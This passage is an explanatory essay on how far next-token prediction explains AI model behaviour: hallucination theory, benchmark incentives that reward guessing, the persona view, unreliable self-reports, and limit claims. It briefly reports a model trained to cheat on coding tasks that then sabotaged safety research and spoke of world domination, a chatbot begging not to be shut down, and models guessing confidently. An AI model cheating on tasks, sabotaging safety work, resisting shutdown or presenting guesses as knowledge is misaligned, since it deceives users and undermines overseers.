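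The theory also gives a rule of thumb for facts that follow no pattern. If 20 percent of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, a base model should get at least about 20 percent of birthdays wrong. The rule builds on Alan Turing's method of estimating how much remains unseen from the share of things seen exactly once.

This explanation depends on pretraining but not on the model producing one word at a time. The proof applies to any system that learns to match a distribution of text, however it produces the words. Kalai and colleagues write that generating one word at a time is statistically no more significant than the fact that people speak one word at a time. They also don't think falsehoods are inevitable in a finished product. A program could answer only what its database and calculator cover, say "I don't know" to everything else, and never be wrong, although it would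 predict ordinary text very poorly.

The theory depends on what counts as a falsehood. *Innovation* (2026) points out that an earlier version, by Kalai and Santosh Vempala, treated a statement as a fact only if it belonged to the range of documents that the training text came from. A true statement outside that range counted as a hallucination. The 2025 version defines errors as plausible falsehoods but assumes that the training data contains none. Real training data contains many, which should raise the error rate.

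Kulveit, von Stengel and Leventov (2023), in *Predictive Minds*, give a different explanation of why models state falsehoods, based on pretraining. They compare pretraining to overhearing conversations that switch every few minutes to other speakers in other years. Someone who hears that a woman drew her sword and cried "Heretics must die!" cannot tell whether this is history, a fantasy story or a video game. To a system that learned everything this way, invented worlds would seem as real as the actual one. They predict that models would state fewer falsehoods if developers presented training documents in a more stable context, but they did not test this.

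Neither account of pretraining explains why models still produce falsehoods after later training meant to reduce them. Kalai and colleagues blame the way developers test models. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined give no credit for "I don't know". If a correct answer earns one point and anything else earns zero, a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than "I don't know".

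They propose telling the model how much a mistake will cost. For example, if a mistake costs nine points, a model that is right with probability p can expect this score from answering:

p − 9(1 − p) = 10p − 9

The expected score for answering is above zero only when the probability of being correct is greater than 0.9, so a less confident model should say that it doesn't know. The argument about incentives is plausible, but Kalai and colleagues did not compare models trained under the two scoring rules.

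### What the label leaves out

Companies pretrain all the leading assistants on next-token prediction, but the assistants differ greatly in how often they guess. The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures this with AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge. Its "hallucination rate" is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model did not answer correctly, including those it declined to answer. In October 2026, the firm reported rates of 50 percent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 11 percent for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4 percent for Gemini 4 Argon in *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*. In November, it reported 59 percent for GPT-6.2 Astra in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*.

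A high guessing rate doesn't necessarily mean many wrong answers. A model that answers 80 of 100 questions correctly and guesses on half of the rest gives 10 wrong answers, while one that answers 40 correctly and guesses on 11 percent of the rest gives about seven. But the difference between 4 and 59 percent matters to a user who wants to know whether a confident answer might be a guess, and "it just predicts the next word" applies equally to all four models.

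Kalai and colleagues' account is more helpful because it draws attention to how each company rewards or penalizes guesses after pretraining. Differences in these rewards and penalties are the most likely explanation, though the test scores cannot confirm it. The rates also show that starting as a text predictor does not by itself determine how much a model guesses.

### The assistant as a character

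Pretraining may also help explain an assistant's personality. A base model can continue text by many kinds of writer, as GPT-3 did when it wrote as Sarah or as Bob. Some researchers think an assistant is another of these characters, which post-training has taught the model to produce almost every time. Kulveit and colleagues describe the underlying idea that a language model simulates whatever produced its training text, including the people who wrote it.

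Murray Shanahan, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds developed the character view in *Role play with large language models* (2023). One of their examples is a game of 20 questions in which the chatbot chooses the object. They argue that, unlike a person, the chatbot does not settle on an object when it says it has thought of one. If the user asks for the answer several times from the same point in the conversation, the chatbot may name a different object each time, and all of them may fit the replies it has already given. This applies to a model that answers at once, since one that writes out hidden reasoning could note down its choice.

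On the same view, a chatbot that begs a user not to shut it down may be playing a part familiar from science fiction. Shanahan and his co-authors warn that a model playing a part could still do real harm if it had access to email or a bank account.

Anthropic's *The persona selection model* (2026) predicts that if post-training selects and refines a character, rewarding one behavior should also bring out other traits of the kind of character that behaves that way. It cites an experiment in which Anthropic's researchers trained Claude to cheat on programming tasks. The model also began to sabotage safety research and talk of wanting world domination. When the researchers instead asked for the cheating during training, the other bad behavior did not follow, presumably because cheating on request is weak evidence of someone's character.

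Both results are good evidence for the character view, because neither would be expected if training simply strengthened the rewarded habit. It is less clear how much of an assistant's behavior the view explains. The models that learned to repeat rare tokens because a reward model scored such text highly were not imitating any recognizable person. Anthropic's researchers also leave open whether the view will stay accurate as companies do more post-training.

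If an assistant learned to speak from human writing, its own reports of experience are weaker evidence that it has any. Such reports are evidence of experience only if they are more likely from a system that has it than from one that doesn't, and a model trained on people's descriptions of their feelings would produce similar ones either way. An assistant's denials are no better as evidence, because developers can train it to deny having feelings. The explanation from training removes one reason for thinking that the assistant has experiences, but it doesn't show that the assistant has none.

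An assistant's account of its own workings can be wrong. When Claude explained how it had added 36 and 59, it described the textbook method, but researchers found that the network had calculated the sum differently. Such reports would be stronger evidence if researchers could change the internal state a report describes and see the report change to match.

### Claims about what models cannot do

Some limit claims about text predictors are specific enough to check against later models.

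In an appendix to their 2020 paper on meaning, Emily Bender and Alexander Koller asked GPT-2 to complete "Three plus five equals". It failed, and they wrote that the problem was beyond GPT-2 "and, we would argue, any pure LM", meaning a language model trained only on text. OpenAI's paper on GPT-3, also from 2020, reported that after seeing some examples, the model added two-digit numbers correctly 100 percent of the time and three-digit numbers 80 percent of the time. OpenAI had trained GPT-3 only to predict text, so later training cannot explain its success. Its sums are therefore not evidence that it did not know what "eight" means. Someone can still hold that view, because Bender and Koller's main argument, that a system cannot learn meaning from text alone, does not depend on the arithmetic example.

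In a March 2023 New York Times essay, *The False Promise of ChatGPT*, Noam Chomsky, Ian Roberts and Jeffrey Watumull argued more broadly that such programs can describe and predict but cannot explain, because they cannot determine what could and could not be the case. They wrote that the programs' predictions "will always be superficial and dubious" because the programs work only with probabilities.

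Mathematical proofs are a good test of this, because a proof shows what must be true and what is impossible. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, with a version that the proof-checking program Lean can verify. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson described the proof that month in *The Mathocalypse*. The result implies that for many optimization problems, doing even slightly better than the standard approximation methods is NP-hard, meaning that no fast method can do it unless every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve, which most computer scientists doubt. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for years, said that the proof contains a completely new construction.

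There have been many other such results. Aaronson (2026), in *More podcasts, conversations, talks*, describes having to update a lecture on the subject each time to add the big theorems AI has proved since the last one. The leading companies use reinforcement learning as well as next-token prediction, so a defender of the essay could reply that these proofs reveal nothing about pure text predictors. Anyone who gives this reply can no longer call an assistant just a text predictor, and the essay was about ChatGPT, which OpenAI had already trained with RLHF.

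Some later claims rest on evidence from models that were already out of date. *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?* (2025) argues that language models have no check on the consistency of their own reasoning. Part of its evidence is a study in which GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 often accepted fallacious arguments unless asked to critique them. Both models were more than two years old by then. Since they could find fallacies when asked, they had the ability but often failed to use it unprompted.

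### What a failure shows

Grzankowski and colleagues describe the usual argument that a model's failure is evidence that it lacks an ability. If the model had the ability, it would succeed on every task for which that ability is enough. It fails on one such task, so we should be less confident that it has the ability. They accept this form of argument but point out that the failure may have another cause.

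Their example is counting the letter "r" in "strawberry", which a tokenizer may split into "str", "aw" and "berry". They compare the resulting errors to a problem with perception, because the model does not receive individual letters. But when McCoy and colleagues asked GPT-4 to spell 1,000 words that it receives as single tokens, it spelled 99.9 percent of them correctly. It had learned which letters the tokens contain, so its trouble with counting must also have come from how it used that knowledge.

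Kalai and colleagues report that when asked how many times "D" occurs in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in each of ten trials. The company's reasoning model, R1, spelled the word out letter by letter and correctly counted one. DeepSeek built both models on the same base text predictor, so the failure did not follow from next-token prediction.

People make predictable mistakes too. Many answer "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, although the story is about Noah. Nobody infers from this that they cannot understand questions. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) compared 142 people with 46 language models on everyday questions about cause and effect. The people averaged 71 percent. Small changes in wording often caused both people and models to fail, and their errors followed similar patterns. Sensitivity to wording is therefore poor evidence that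 models, unlike people, do not reason.

The same study bears out one of McCoy and colleagues' expectations from 2023, that models would be sensitive to how a task is phrased. At that time, GPT-4 multiplied three-digit numbers correctly 46 percent of the time when they were written in digits, but only 17 percent when they were written in words with alternating capitals. The preference for likely answers also persisted in o1, as they would have expected. Kalai and colleagues warned in 2025 that models would keep guessing while tests rewarded it, and a year later two leading models still guessed on at least half of the questions they could not answer correctly. Chomsky and his co-authors were also right that language models need far more text than a child hears before learning to talk.

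Most of the predictions that held were that something would be harder or more frequent for a model with a certain history, while those that failed were that something was impossible. Next-token training makes some errors more likely, but proving that a model cannot do a task requires ruling out every way it might do the task, including ways its developers have not yet trained it to use.

### Falling prediction loss and the word "just"

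In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki argues that tracking how well models predict text is the key to understanding progress in AI. He describes a base model as a compressor, which is mathematically equivalent to a predictor. A compression program can give likely tokens shorter codes than unlikely ones, and the best code for a token with predicted probability p is about −log₂ p bits long. On OpenAI's test code, GPT-3.5's loss of 0.99 corresponds to 1.43 bits per token, and the recent model's 0.76 corresponds to 1.10 bits.

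OpenAI connects seemingly small improvements in loss with large changes in ability. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), the company says a model with a loss of about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics, and it expects further transformative abilities at about 0.68 to 0.70. Cotra and Denain calculate that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and has since fallen by about 0.156 a year.

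Important improvements can have little effect on average loss, because most tokens are easy to predict. Suppose one token in 100 depends on getting a difficult step right, and a better model raises that token's probability from 0.01 to 0.9. The loss on that token falls by ln 90, or about 4.5, but the average loss falls by only 0.045. At the earlier rate, that drop in the average would have taken about two years.

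Better prediction may not cause all of the improvement in ability that accompanies lower loss, since developers change many things between one model and the next. Ability has sometimes improved without better prediction. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) notes that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but overall capability scores of 127 and 149, and that much of the gain came from reinforcement learning.

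Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* looks for the same effect in reasoning models with public weights. Among models with equally good base predictors, scores on a combined index of many benchmarks still rose 52 percent as fast as the best scores overall, with a plausible range of 35 to 75 percent. Ivanov is unsure whether the leading companies' models follow the same pattern, but if they do, about half of recent progress would have continued without any improvement in next-token prediction.

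"Just" can mean that next-token prediction is all there is to an assistant, or that next-token prediction is trivial. The gains at a fixed loss are evidence against the first meaning, because they came from something other than better prediction of text, and OpenAI's record is evidence against the second. Working out what should come next helps a model predict the next line of a correct proof or a working program, so a low enough loss may be difficult to reach without abilities that people would ordinarily call mathematical or technical. Someone who thinks, as Pachocki does, that pretraining provides most of an assistant's intelligence therefore has a good reason to drop "just" while still saying that the assistant predicts the next token.
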